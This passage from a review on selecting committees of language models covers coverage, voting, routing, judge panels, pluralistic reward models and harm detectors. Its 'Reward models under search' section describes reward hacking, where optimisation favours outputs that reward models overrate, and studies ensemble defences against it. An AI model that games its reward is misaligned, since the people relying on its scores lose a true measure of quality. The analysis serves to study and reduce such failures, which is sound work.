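Only the first lead is clearly larger than chance would explain. The standard error of the difference depends on how much the two committees' successes overlap, which the study doesn't report. Even with the least favourable overlap, the lead is two standard errors with three members and more than four standard errors with seven. The lead over random committees is less certain, particularly with seven members, although it would be surprising if a few hundred random draws produced committees as good as those from greedy selection.

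In the pairwise experiment, the lottery lost to its strongest rival on five test questions, and the three top-ranked models lost to theirs on twelve. If all five were among the twelve, equally good committees would differ this much by chance about 1.6% of the time; if none were, about 14% of the time. The lottery's advantage with three members is therefore plausible but not established, and with seven members it is less than one question.

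### How much complementarity other pools contain

Several other studies from 2026 measured how much models complement one another in pools not built from language specialists. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models that were current in June, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 66 models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) ran eight small open models, and *FindStatBench* (2026) had eleven models write code for problems in combinatorics.

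| Pool | Tasks | Best single model | At least one model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 15 models | Mostly easy mix | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| Chen, 15 models | MMLU-Pro | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Lu and colleagues, 66 models | MMLU-Pro | 90.3% | 99.4% |
| Lu and colleagues, 66 models | GPQA | 80.3% | 99.6% |
| Shihab and colleagues, 8 models | MMLU | 60.7% | 91.3% |
| Shihab and colleagues, 8 models | School mathematics | 66.0% | 86.0% |
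| *FindStatBench*, 11 models | Combinatorics code | 49.3% | 60.5% |

The last column is the coverage of the whole pool, so a committee of three would usually have less. Lucky guesses also raise the coverage on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice tests. If eight models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time. Chen's test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, is a useful check because it leaves out the answer options. In that test, no model answered correctly on 12.7% of the questions.

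Using the same questions to pick the best single model and to measure the gap adds further uncertainty. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 300 science questions, Shihab and colleagues found a gap of 9.7 points between the pool's coverage and the accuracy of its best model. An ordinary 95% interval for this gap runs from 6.6 to 13.6 points, but it treats the best model as if the researchers had chosen it in advance. Their corrected interval runs from 1.6 to 18.1 points because it allows for error in the accuracy of all eight models, any of which might be the best.

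Luck also affects coverage when a model gives different answers to the same question. If a model solves each task half the time, at random, two runs of it will together cover 75% of tasks on average, even though a model can't complement itself. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) separates the effect of different strengths from the effect of repeated attempts by running three models 30 times on each problem. The best model solved 96.1% of problems on average. Choosing the model with the highest success rate on each problem would raise this to 97.4%, a gain of 1.3 points from the models' different strengths. Running all three and counting any success gives 98.0%, and the extra 0.6 points come from having several attempts. With only one recorded run per model, the measured coverage could have been anything from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on the run.

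On harder tasks, several attempts can add much more. In *FindStatBench*, one mid-tier model solved 37.0% of a subset of 497 tasks per run, and 46.9% in at least one of five runs. This 9.9-point gain is close to the 11.25 points by which all eleven models together beat the best single model on the full set. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and a weaker model has more room to improve. But an organisation should include second and third runs of its best model among the candidates, since they may add as much as a new supplier.

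Luck doesn't fully explain the pool's coverage, though. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) collected ten answers from each of nine models on 5,000 questions and counted a model as successful on a question only if most of its answers were right. Coverage stayed close to the 82.7% measured from single answers, while the study's best method for choosing one model per question reached 68.4%, so the models did have different strengths.

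### Does choosing for complementarity help elsewhere?

Shihab and colleagues tested greedy selection most directly. They fixed one model in advance and used greedy selection to add the models that solved most of its failures, in 1,120 settings. Greedy selection averaged 99.7% of the best possible result and never fell below 84.9%, far above its guaranteed minimum of 63%. On held-out questions, however, its committees' coverage was usually within the range of randomly chosen committees. With eight models there are at most 70 committees of any one size, and many of them share most of their members, so a random committee is often a good one.

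Large pools can have many interchangeable committees too. Lu and colleagues counted how often one model alone had the best score on a question. This happened on 8.4% of questions in Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level mathematics problems, and on about 1% or fewer in their other three benchmarks. An insurer would gain little from an elaborate search if one model alone was best as rarely as in those three benchmarks.

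Choosing the strongest models also works better in some pools than it did in the five-language experiment. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that the k models with the highest average accuracy consistently had higher coverage than random sets, and left choosing complementary models to future work. *FlexRouter* (2026) selects complementary sets and reports higher coverage than strong alternatives, but it chooses a new set for each task instead of one fixed committee.

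Choosing models merely because they behave differently can make results worse. Lu and colleagues grouped their 66 models into eight clusters by their patterns of scores and took one model from each. A program then picked one of the eight models for each Omni-MATH problem. The program's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.080 lower than when it picked from the eight models with the highest averages. The clustered set looked better only when each set was compared with the best its own members could have done, and that best was lower for the clustered set. The experiment measured the answers a program picked, not coverage, but clustering is risky for coverage too, because it includes a weak model if that model's failures follow an unusual pattern.

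Measuring how similar the models are two at a time isn't enough either. Suppose there are four equally common tasks, and three models each solve two of them:

| Pool | Model A | Model B | Model C | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 100% |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 75% |

In both pools, every model has an accuracy of 50% and every pair shares exactly one task, yet the second trio misses a task that the first one solves. Chen proves in general that pairwise correlations between models' errors cannot determine how often all the models fail together. In a pool of 67 models tested on 330 competition mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2% of the problems, but they actually failed on 5.2%. That is only 17 problems, but even the low end of the 95% interval (3.0% to 8.1%)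 is above the prediction. The insurer therefore has to look at all three models' results on the same claims to find out what a trio covers.

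## Getting one answer out of several models

Coverage and the winning value θ both score a committee by its best member's output on each task. But the insurer pays one amount on a claim and sends one letter, so something has to pick one of the three outputs. This *selector* may be a person, a program that checks answers, a scoring model or a vote. The committee does as well as its best member on each task only if the selector can recognise the best output.

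For some tasks, one success among several attempts is enough because the good answer can be picked out. A proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, a good test suite does nearly the same for code, and a user with several drafts can keep the one they like. The best-member measure counts a committee as successful if any member succeeds, but Neoh and colleagues describe a case where this measure fails. A scientist asks several models for hypotheses, and one model is right while the others are wrong but plausible. The measure counts this as a success, yet the scientist may spend a year on a wrong hypothesis.

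An imperfect checker can still be useful. Suppose three models each solve 70% of tasks, independently, and an organisation uses the first output that passes its tests. If the tests accept every correct output and no wrong ones, the organisation gets a correct output on 97.3% of tasks. That figure falls to 90.8% if the tests also accept 20% of wrong outputs, and to 82.1% if they accept half of them.

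### What a selector can lose

*Realised accuracy* is the share of tasks on which the final answer is right. For any selector that returns one member's output,

realised accuracy = coverage − P(some member is right and the selector picks a wrong answer).

The selector can be right only on tasks where at least one member of the ensemble is right. The last term counts the tasks where a member is right but the selector picks a wrong answer.

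A majority vote can miss many right answers that at least one model gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, so the vote missed an available right answer on 14.1% of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 15 models, scored 90.5% on its own, which was better than the vote.

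The three independent models from the earlier example have a coverage of 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%. Without a checker, picking one of their answers at random gives 70% accuracy. A majority vote succeeds when at least two models are right, which has probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. The 18.9-point gap between coverage and majority-vote accuracy comes from the tasks that exactly one model solves. The 78.4% figure assumes that on these tasks the two wrong models give the same answer and outvote the right one. If wrong answers always differed, these tasks would end in three-way ties, and breaking the ties at random would raise accuracy to 84.7%.

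Adding a member never lowers coverage, because any question an existing member answers correctly stays covered. But the new member can give the selector another wrong answer to pick, which can lower realised accuracy. For example, if two independent models that are each right 60% of the time join one that is right 90% of the time, coverage rises from 90% to 98.4%, but a majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time.

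The same thing happens with real models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) combined the answers of four language models on MMLU, and the majority was right 89.3% of the time. Adding four weaker models from the same families lowered this to 87.2%.

### Voting with and without weights

A majority vote needs no human judgments, which makes it the obvious first choice. It needs answers that can match exactly, so it works for payout figures but not for letters. Its classic justification is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter on a yes/no question is right more than half the time, independently of the others, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

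Votes can also carry weights. For independent models on questions with K options, the best weight for a model with accuracy p is

ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)),

which gives a model that guesses at random no weight at all. With two options, a 90% model has a weight of 2.20 and a 60% model has 0.41. Two of the weaker models have 0.81 between them, so they never outvote the stronger one, and accuracy returns to 90%. Ai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers does better if the models are independent given the correct answer. The weighted vote beats its best member whenever that member's weight is less than the sum of the others'. For example, models with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70% reach 82.6% together.

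The weights depend on each model's accuracy, which an organisation normally learns by judging outputs. Ai and colleagues show how to do without these judgments by looking at how often the models agree. In their example, four models answer yes/no questions. Two are experts that are always right, and two guess. On a quarter of questions both guessers are wrong, so the vote is tied and a coin toss decides. The majority vote is therefore right seven times in eight. But agreement over many questions shows which models are the experts, because they always agree with each other, while each guesser agrees with any other model only half the time.

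Their method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, uses these agreement rates. It scores each answer by taking its actual votes and subtracting the votes it would be expected to get if the other models had answered differently, then picks the answer with the highest score. In the example, that answer is always right. The agreement rates can also be used to estimate accuracies for the weighted vote. The table gives the results for the four stronger models.

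| Task | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Weighted vote, estimated accuracies | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which answer people prefer | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health program | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The improvements over majority voting are real but small, and the best single model still does better on MMLU. Ai and colleagues object to comparing against the best single model because nobody can identify it without correct answers. That objection is fair for someone labelling a new dataset, but less so for an insurer that has just paid for thousands of judgments to choose its committee.

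Agreement is also a risky guide to accuracy, because two near copies of a poor model will agree with each other, and a method that estimates accuracy from agreement would overrate them. When Ai and colleagues used two models from every family, their weighted vote still beat majority voting, but it scored 88.6% on MMLU, against 90.4% with only the four stronger models.

### How often models make the same mistake

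*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Buying from three suppliers is therefore a weak safeguard against shared errors, and it may become weaker as models improve.

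Coverage suffers when models fail on the same tasks, whether or not they give the same wrong answer, because a task that every member misses is lost either way. For voting, it also matters whether the wrong answers match, because identical ones can add up to a majority while different ones split the vote. In Manrique and colleagues' test, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

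To see the effect of shared failures, suppose every model fails on the same 20% of tasks. On the rest, the models fail independently, at a rate that keeps each model's overall accuracy at 70%.

| | Coverage, 3 models | Majority vote, 3 models | Coverage, 9 models | Majority vote, 9 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 97.3% | 78.4% | 99.998% | 90.1% |
| 20% of tasks defeat every model | 79.8% | 76.6% | 80.0% | 79.8% |

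With three models, shared failures reduce coverage by 17.5 points but voting accuracy by less than two points. They also mean that adding more models barely increases coverage. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a more general version of this limit. If every pair of models has equally correlated errors, the ensemble's error rate need not approach zero as more models are added.

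Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If φ (phi) is the average correlation between two models' errors, k models are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their φ was 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 votes, and at that correlation no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When they were unanimous they were right 91% of the time.

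Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% on three datasets, while its best member scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's score and the score expected if its members voted independently, even with the correct answers available.

Some of this agreement may not be error. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, but the sentences were chosen partly because people disagree about them, so nine models may share a defensible minority reading. Tests can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and the paper attributes agreement of this kind to flaws in the test. The hardest questions on Colombian law included two about a document that the models never received,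 and one with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Diversity helps a vote when the members are about equally good. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared its 200 most diverse ensembles with others of similar ability. The diverse ones gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine, though the differences were mostly around one question in a hundred. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the diverse ensembles gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions but also 1.2 fewer right ones, because they left more questions unanswered. An insurer might welcome this trade-off if a wrong payout costs much more than passing the claim to a handler.

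Mixing models of unequal ability can lower accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models, and on hard questions a trio's majority vote scored on average ten points lower than its best member. When the models were similarly accurate, a mixed trio beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average.

### Choosing a model before it answers

A *router* reads the task and picks one model to run. This saves money, since the organisation pays for one output instead of three, but the router needs training data that show which models succeed on which tasks, or which outputs people prefer. RouteLLM (2024) learned from preference data when to use a strong model and when a weaker one was good enough. LLM-Blender (2023) instead compared the models' outputs in pairs and fused the best ones into a new text. A fused answer can in principle be right when every member is wrong,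 so coverage doesn't limit it.

Later routers have improved little on the best single model. Shihab and colleagues found that their best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap between the best model's accuracy and the pool's coverage. On MMLU, the gap was 30.7 points and the router gained 2.3. After allowing for the choice among eleven policies, the data were consistent with no gain. *The Routing Plateau* tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below coverage. The top five methods were within 0.22 points of one another on average, and a simple method that looks up similar past questions did as well as much more complex ones.

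*The Routing Plateau* argues that routers learn which models are strong in general but little about which model will solve a particular task. On one benchmark, questions that at most three of nine models could answer made up 14% of the total but 65% of the routers' shortfall. Combining ten times as much training data with larger text encoders and further fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. When Chen used a language model as the router and gave it a description of every candidate's strengths, it sent every question to the model with the best overall score.

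This hurts complementary committees in particular, because their extra coverage comes from tasks that only one or two members solve, and routers do worst on those tasks. In *LLMRouterBench*, two of the leading routers were right on less than a quarter of the questions that at most three of twenty models could answer. Picking a model at random would have been right on at most 15% of them.

No router could recover the whole gap, because part of it is luck. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) examined five versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used for training. Together they seemed to offer 11.3 points more than the best version alone, but a test for sampling noise reproduced 9.6 of those points. When the researchers built in predictable differences between models, a router recovered about half the gap. A router also can't recover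 the part of the gap that comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

*Zoom Consistency* (2026) gives exactly how good a selector must be to beat the stronger of the paper's two models, a specialist and a generalist that locate items on a computer screen.

| Outcome | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Both right | 883 |
| Only the specialist right | 383 |
| Only the generalist right | 79 |
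| Both wrong | 236 |

The choice matters only on the 462 tasks in the middle two rows. A selector beats the specialist if it gains more of the 79 tasks than it loses of the 383. A selector that picks the right model 80% of the time in both rows gains 63 tasks and loses 77, so the organisation would do better without it. To break even, it needs to be right about 83% of the time. The required accuracy rises as the committee becomes more one-sided.

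### Choosing after the models have answered

A scoring model sees the members' outputs, so it has more information than a router. But the organisation has to run every member and needs a scorer that can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared language-model judges with majority voting. When right answers were a small minority of six candidates, the judge beat the vote by 40.1 points, because a vote almost never finds a lone right answer. When at least a quarter of the candidates were right, the vote beat the judge by 4.0 points, and by 8.2 points with sixteen candidates. A committee chosen for coverage will often have only one member with the right answer, so a judge suits it better than a vote.

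But the judge can share the members' mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same ones. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. Using several scorers helps most if the organisation knows which to trust. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that combinations of the most reliable scorers did far better than the baselines, but identifying those scorers required correct answers to compare against.

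An organisation can also keep adjusting its ensemble after deployment. In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami score every member's answer after each task, then change the voting weights or drop members that lower the vote's accuracy. Older online methods settle on the best single model, whereas theirs aim for the best voting committee. Their methods need a steady supply of judgments on live work, which Neoh and colleagues' model rules out. An insurer that already audits some of its claims could use those audits as the judgments.

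### Choosing the pool and choosing the answer

One reason to choose a committee by coverage, even with selectors this weak, is that coverage limits how often any selector can be right. A router, vote or judge that returns a member's output can be right only when at least one member is. Chen points out that this makes it easy to test whether a selector could be worthwhile before building one. In the pool of 67 models, coverage on the mathematics problems was 94.8% and the best model scored 83.6%, so a selector could add at most 11.2 points there. If that gain wouldn't justify the cost of the extra model calls, there is no need to try one.

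Measuring coverage and selection separately also shows which one to fix. If an insurer's trio covers 75% of claims and the final answers are right on 73%, a better selector can add only two points, so the insurer needs different models. If the trio covers 95% instead, the insurer should work on the selector. A pool with high coverage also becomes more useful whenever someone builds a better checker, without any new judgments of the candidates.

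The separation is misleading when the best pool for a perfect selector is a poor one for the selector the organisation has. The four candidates in the ten-task example show how much the two can differ. In that example, the vote succeeds on a task only if at least two of the three members do.

| Committee | Coverage | Majority vote | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 90% | 50% | 47% |
| A, C, D | 90% | 40% | 43% |
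| B, C, D | 90% | 30% | 40% |
| A, B, D | 70% | 60% | 50% |

The committee with the lowest coverage is best for both a vote and a random pick, and even then the vote only matches A's accuracy. With a random pick, realised accuracy is the average of the members' accuracies, so the top three models on the leaderboard are always the best choice. Similarly, Liu and Etesami prove that if models err independently, the best committee for a majority vote always consists of the most accurate models, although how many to include depends on their accuracies.

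Greedy selection also loses its guarantee here, because the guarantee requires diminishing returns. In a vote among three models, the second model to succeed on a task adds more than the first, since it takes two correct votes to decide the result.

There is evidence of this conflict in real pools. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of choosing models for routing, voting and judging on hard science questions. Larger pools often did worse than their best member. Choosing all the candidates from one family gained the most over a single model, though someone looking for complementary failures would be unlikely to try that first.

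An insurer that plans to use a vote or a router should therefore choose its committee by realised accuracy. If it has stored every candidate's answers and a judgment of each answer, it can replay the vote for all 9,880 trios and score each candidate alone, without asking the handlers for more feedback. Failure-conditioned greedy selection doesn't collect enough data for this. It collects no feedback on a new candidate's answers to claims the committee already handles, where the new candidate could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

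## Uses in aligning AI systems and choosing among them

The candidates in a selection problem could be models that do an organisation's work, automatic judges, models trained on different values, or detectors that look for harmful outputs. Coverage and the winning value θ are both based on the assumption that one good member is enough, and whether that is true depends on the use.

| Use | Candidates | Tasks | A yes means | Is one success enough? | Evidence |
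|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Models with prompts | Pieces of work | The output is right | If something can pick it out | Demonstrated on stored benchmark results |
| Judging outputs | Judges or reward models | Outputs that people have judged | The verdict matches theirs | No | Demonstrated with measures other than coverage |
| Serving different values | Differently trained models | Users with requests | The output suits the user | If users can find their model | Demonstrated on reward scores and recorded votes; extrapolation for real users |
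| Catching harm | Detectors or tests | Harmful outputs | The detector raises an alarm | Yes, but false alarms add up | Extrapolation |

### Models to deploy

The first use is the insurer's problem, the one Neoh and colleagues address. Their experiments support choosing models that complement each other from a pool of specialists, but they used stored results and did not test a committee in daily use.

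Large pools are a practical obstacle because the number of queries grows with the number of candidates, and public collections now hold hundreds of thousands of models. *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to shorten the list without running any candidate. Its system learns from 1.62 million published results, which cover 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets. It predicts how well a model will do on a new dataset by adding two scores, one based only on the model's size and architecture, and the other on how well the model suits the dataset, the kind of task and the measure of success. During training, a model's identity is sometimes hidden so that the system also learns from names and descriptions, which lets it rank models that nobody has tested yet.

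When routers chose among the recommended models, their question-answering scores rose by up to 81% in relative terms, roughly equivalent to a rise from 20% to 36%. But the system scores each model separately and takes the top K, so it may recommend several that fail on the same questions. The insurer could use the system to narrow thousands of models to forty, but it would still need its own judgments to find three that complement each other.

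### Panels of automatic judges

Researchers often use models to judge other models because they can't get enough human verdicts. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed four scores for each of ten models on 300 patient records, or 12,000 scores. It averaged the scores from a hand-picked jury (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) and calibrated them on 300 scores from expert panels. The jury generally agreed well with the experts but was consistently stricter.

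An organisation can choose a jury by checking each judge against outputs that people have already judged. Coverage is useless for this, because a judge that accepts everything and a judge that rejects everything together have 100% coverage, since one of them always agrees with the human verdict. The jury has to be scored on its combined verdict instead, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection no longer applies.

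Even so, the most accurate judges don't necessarily make the best panel. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on four datasets of 1,000 items each. Three involve drawing inferences from short texts and have 100 human labels per item, and the fourth involves judging whether online comments are toxic. The researchers scored the majority vote of every panel of five and every panel of seven, about 3.6 million panels per dataset. For both panel sizes on all four datasets, some other panel beat the one made up of the most accurate judges.

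Replacing at most two members of that panel raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Choosing instead the swaps that made the panel's errors most diverse, while still requiring higher accuracy, raised it by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Those swaps replaced judges from the top six with judges ranked 15th to 32nd, because the strongest judges largely duplicated one another.

These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items and had 3,645 ways to swap one or two members of a panel of five. A gain of 0.7 points is only seven items. An organisation that copies this search should score its chosen panel on new items.

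Li and colleagues also expressed the panel's accuracy as an equivalent number of people. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, an ideal panel's votes would split the same way. When m randomly chosen people label an item, the average squared error of their split is proportional to 1/m, so any panel's error equals that of some number of people. On the three inference datasets, all 32 judges together were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people, and on toxic comments a different set of 32 was equivalent to 1.5. Asking four people about each item would therefore show the spread of opinion better than asking all 32 judges. Doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would add the equivalent of about 0.1 people.

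The reason is again shared errors. In Kohli's panel of nine, worth 2.18 independent votes, five judges already supplied 1.96 on average. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* gives a formula for the lowest error that such a panel can reach on true/false questions. It assumes that each question has a hidden difficulty that affects every judge, and that ρ (rho) measures how strongly this difficulty ties the judges together. If each judge has an error rate of e, the panel's error rate never falls below

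Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. With an error rate of 20% and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 11.7%, no matter how many judges vote. The paper's own method adds the model that provides the most new information about the right answer, given the models already chosen. It consistently did better than taking the most accurate models on medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews. This is good evidence that greedy selection can work for voting panels, but it measures information instead of coverage.

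A panel can also change from item to item. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) predicts how reliable each judge will be on a particular text, keeps the K judges with the highest predicted reliability, and weights their scores by it. The selected judges can still make the same mistakes as one another.

When experts disagree, their average score can hide a minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners gave the same exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8, while three judge models gave it between 5.5 and 6. Two examiners read the contested point one way and the third read it another way, so the average leans towards the majority. Choosing judges by their agreement with that average filters out any judge that shares the third examiner's reading. An insurer that chose judges this way would lose the minority view if its claims handlers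 were split over an exclusion clause.

### Reward models under search

A *reward model* is a model trained to score outputs as people would. Developers use reward models to train other models and to pick the best of several outputs. Both uses favour high scores, so they also favour outputs that the reward model overrates. This is called *reward hacking*, and a common defence is to average several reward models.

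*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) calculates how much averaging the scores of several reward models protects against reward hacking. Kohli's formula for independent votes applies here too. If the errors of five reward models have an average correlation of 0.5, the five are equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones, and adding more models with the same average correlation can't raise that number above two. Choosing among more outputs then magnifies the remaining error. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K outputs, the bound on how much the winner's score overstates its quality grows in proportion to √(ln K), so going from 2 outputs to 32 raises the bound by a factor of 2.2.

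Comparing the reward models with one another can't reveal an error they all share. If they all score flattering letters half a point too high, they give the same scores as they would if those letters really were half a point better. Only outside evidence, such as human verdicts or a program that checks answers, can distinguish the two cases.

Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five scoring models on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one was right on 37% of the 120 test problems. The average of all five scorers picked a right answer on 10% of problems, so it missed most of the right answers available. That was still 2.8 percentage points better than single scorers did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging reduced score inflation more clearly than it improved the choice of answers. None of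 the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably picked better answers than a plain average.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and adds that their cost makes them impractical for organisations that train only one reward model per domain. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) avoids training reward models by having three or four models from different families vote on the answer. Voting selected answers better than trained reward models did. It fails when the models share a misconception, and it doesn't beat the strongest model when the others are much weaker.

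### Models for people with different values

A developer could also train several models on different balances of values, so that each user gets one that suits them. The best-member value applies here if users can find that model by trying a few or by saying what they want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) deals with the opposite case, in which the developer can't tell what type of user is asking and a single model has to serve everyone.

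In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of models as a covering problem. They start with several reward functions, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and describe a user's values by weights on these functions that add up to 1. Their method, PALM, looks for a small set of models such that, for every weighting, at least one model in the set scores nearly as well as a model trained for that weighting.

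1. PALM lays out a grid of weightings.
2. It trains a model for one weighting and works out which other weightings that model already serves well enough. It trains another model only if some weighting on the grid remains uncovered.
3. It uses greedy selection to keep a smaller set of models that still covers the grid.

Step 2 needs an upper limit on the score a model could reach at a weighting PALM hasn't trained a model for. The best possible score halfway between two weightings is never higher than the average of the best possible scores at those two weightings. If those are 10 and 8, the best possible score halfway is at most 9. A model that already scores 8.8 there is within 2.2% of the best, so training another for that weighting would gain little.

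In one experiment, PALM trained only 11 or 12 models from a grid of 14,911 weightings of four reward functions, and kept five. Across four experiments, its sets of up to six models generally came closer to the best possible scores than sets of the same size with evenly spaced or random weightings. Even spacing is wasteful when different weightings produce nearly the same replies. For example, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model that weighted two goals equally gave almost the same reply as a model that put all its weight on one of them. PALM instead chose a 70:30 weighting, which produced a different reply.

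These experiments measured reward scores for held-out weightings. Real users might have values that no weighting of the available reward functions describes.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines a weighted set of reward models as *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the share of the weight that favors an answer equals the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A single reward model has to favor one of them, so its squared error is at least 0.3² = 0.09. Two reward models can match the vote exactly if the one that favors A has 70% of the weight and the one that favors B has 30%. The method adds reward models one at a time and trains each on the error left by the earlier ones.

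Halpern and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models on four datasets, three with human votes and one with votes derived from models' scores. Two to four reward models were enough to get a lower error than any single one could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. They also prove that the number of models needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on how many people there are.

Matching votes on pairs still doesn't guarantee that each person gets a suitable model. In the earlier example of two populations with identical totals, the six options could be answers to one request. Two reward models, one ranking them ABCDEF with 60% of the weight and the other FEDCBA with 40%, match the vote on every pair in both populations. In the first population, everyone's favourite is A or F, the top choices of the two models. In the second, half the people have B or C as their favourite,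 which neither model ranks first, and nobody has F. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that votes on pairs can't determine how often each answer is a person's favourite.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that personalisation can narrow what people see and reinforce the views they already hold. A small set of models limits both effects, since nobody gets a model made for them alone. A developer can also remove extreme models from the set, and Halpern and colleagues show how to do this with a limited loss of calibration.

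### When one harmful output is enough

Coverage measures only a committee's best output. This is a serious flaw if the other outputs can do damage, such as when a user sees every draft or three AI agents can each send payments. If each member independently produces a harmful output on 1% of tasks, at least one of three does so on 3.0% of tasks and at least one of ten on 9.6%. Adding a member can never lower this risk, for the same reason it can never lower coverage.

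Choosing for complementarity can make the problem worse. When feedback records only whether a model succeeded, a polite refusal and a dangerous answer count as the same failure. In the ten-task example, candidate C joined the committee because it solved three tasks that A missed. C's responses on the seven tasks it failed had no effect on the choice.

The insurer could also ask whether each output would cause harm, and exclude candidates whose outputs are harmful too often. A committee's rate of harm is at most the sum of its members' rates, however much their harmful outputs overlap, so three members with rates of at most 0.1% have a combined rate of at most 0.3%. But confirming with 95% confidence that a member's rate is that low takes about 3,000 of its outputs, none of them harmful. This is feasible for three finalists but much harder for forty candidates, which would require about 120,000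 outputs.

The risk also depends on what one member can do alone. If a payment goes out only when all three models approve it, a wrong payment requires three mistakes. Adding members makes a wrong payment less likely but also holds up more valid claims. When any member can cause harm alone, coverage is the wrong goal unless a reliable check comes before the outputs take effect.

### Detectors and tests

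With detectors, one success is enough because a single alarm can stop an output. Coverage is then the share of harmful outputs that at least one detector catches, and there is no need to choose among the members' answers. Greedy selection adds the detector that catches the most harmful outputs missed so far. The theory fits this use better mathematically than any of the others, but applying it to detectors is an extrapolation, since the experiments by Neoh and colleagues did not include them.

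False alarms accumulate too. If five detectors each independently flag 5% of harmless outputs, together they flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful and the detectors together catch 95% of those. Out of 100,000 outputs, they stop 95 harmful ones and about 22,600 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 240 is real. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each detector could flag only about 1% of harmless outputs, and would probably miss more harmful ones as a result.

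The detectors in the best set would catch different harmful outputs but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones. To find this set, the organisation needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless outputs, and it should choose the set that catches the most harmful outputs while staying below a limit on false alarms. Adaptive questioning saves little here because a person has to label each output only once, and running every detector on every output usually takes little compute.

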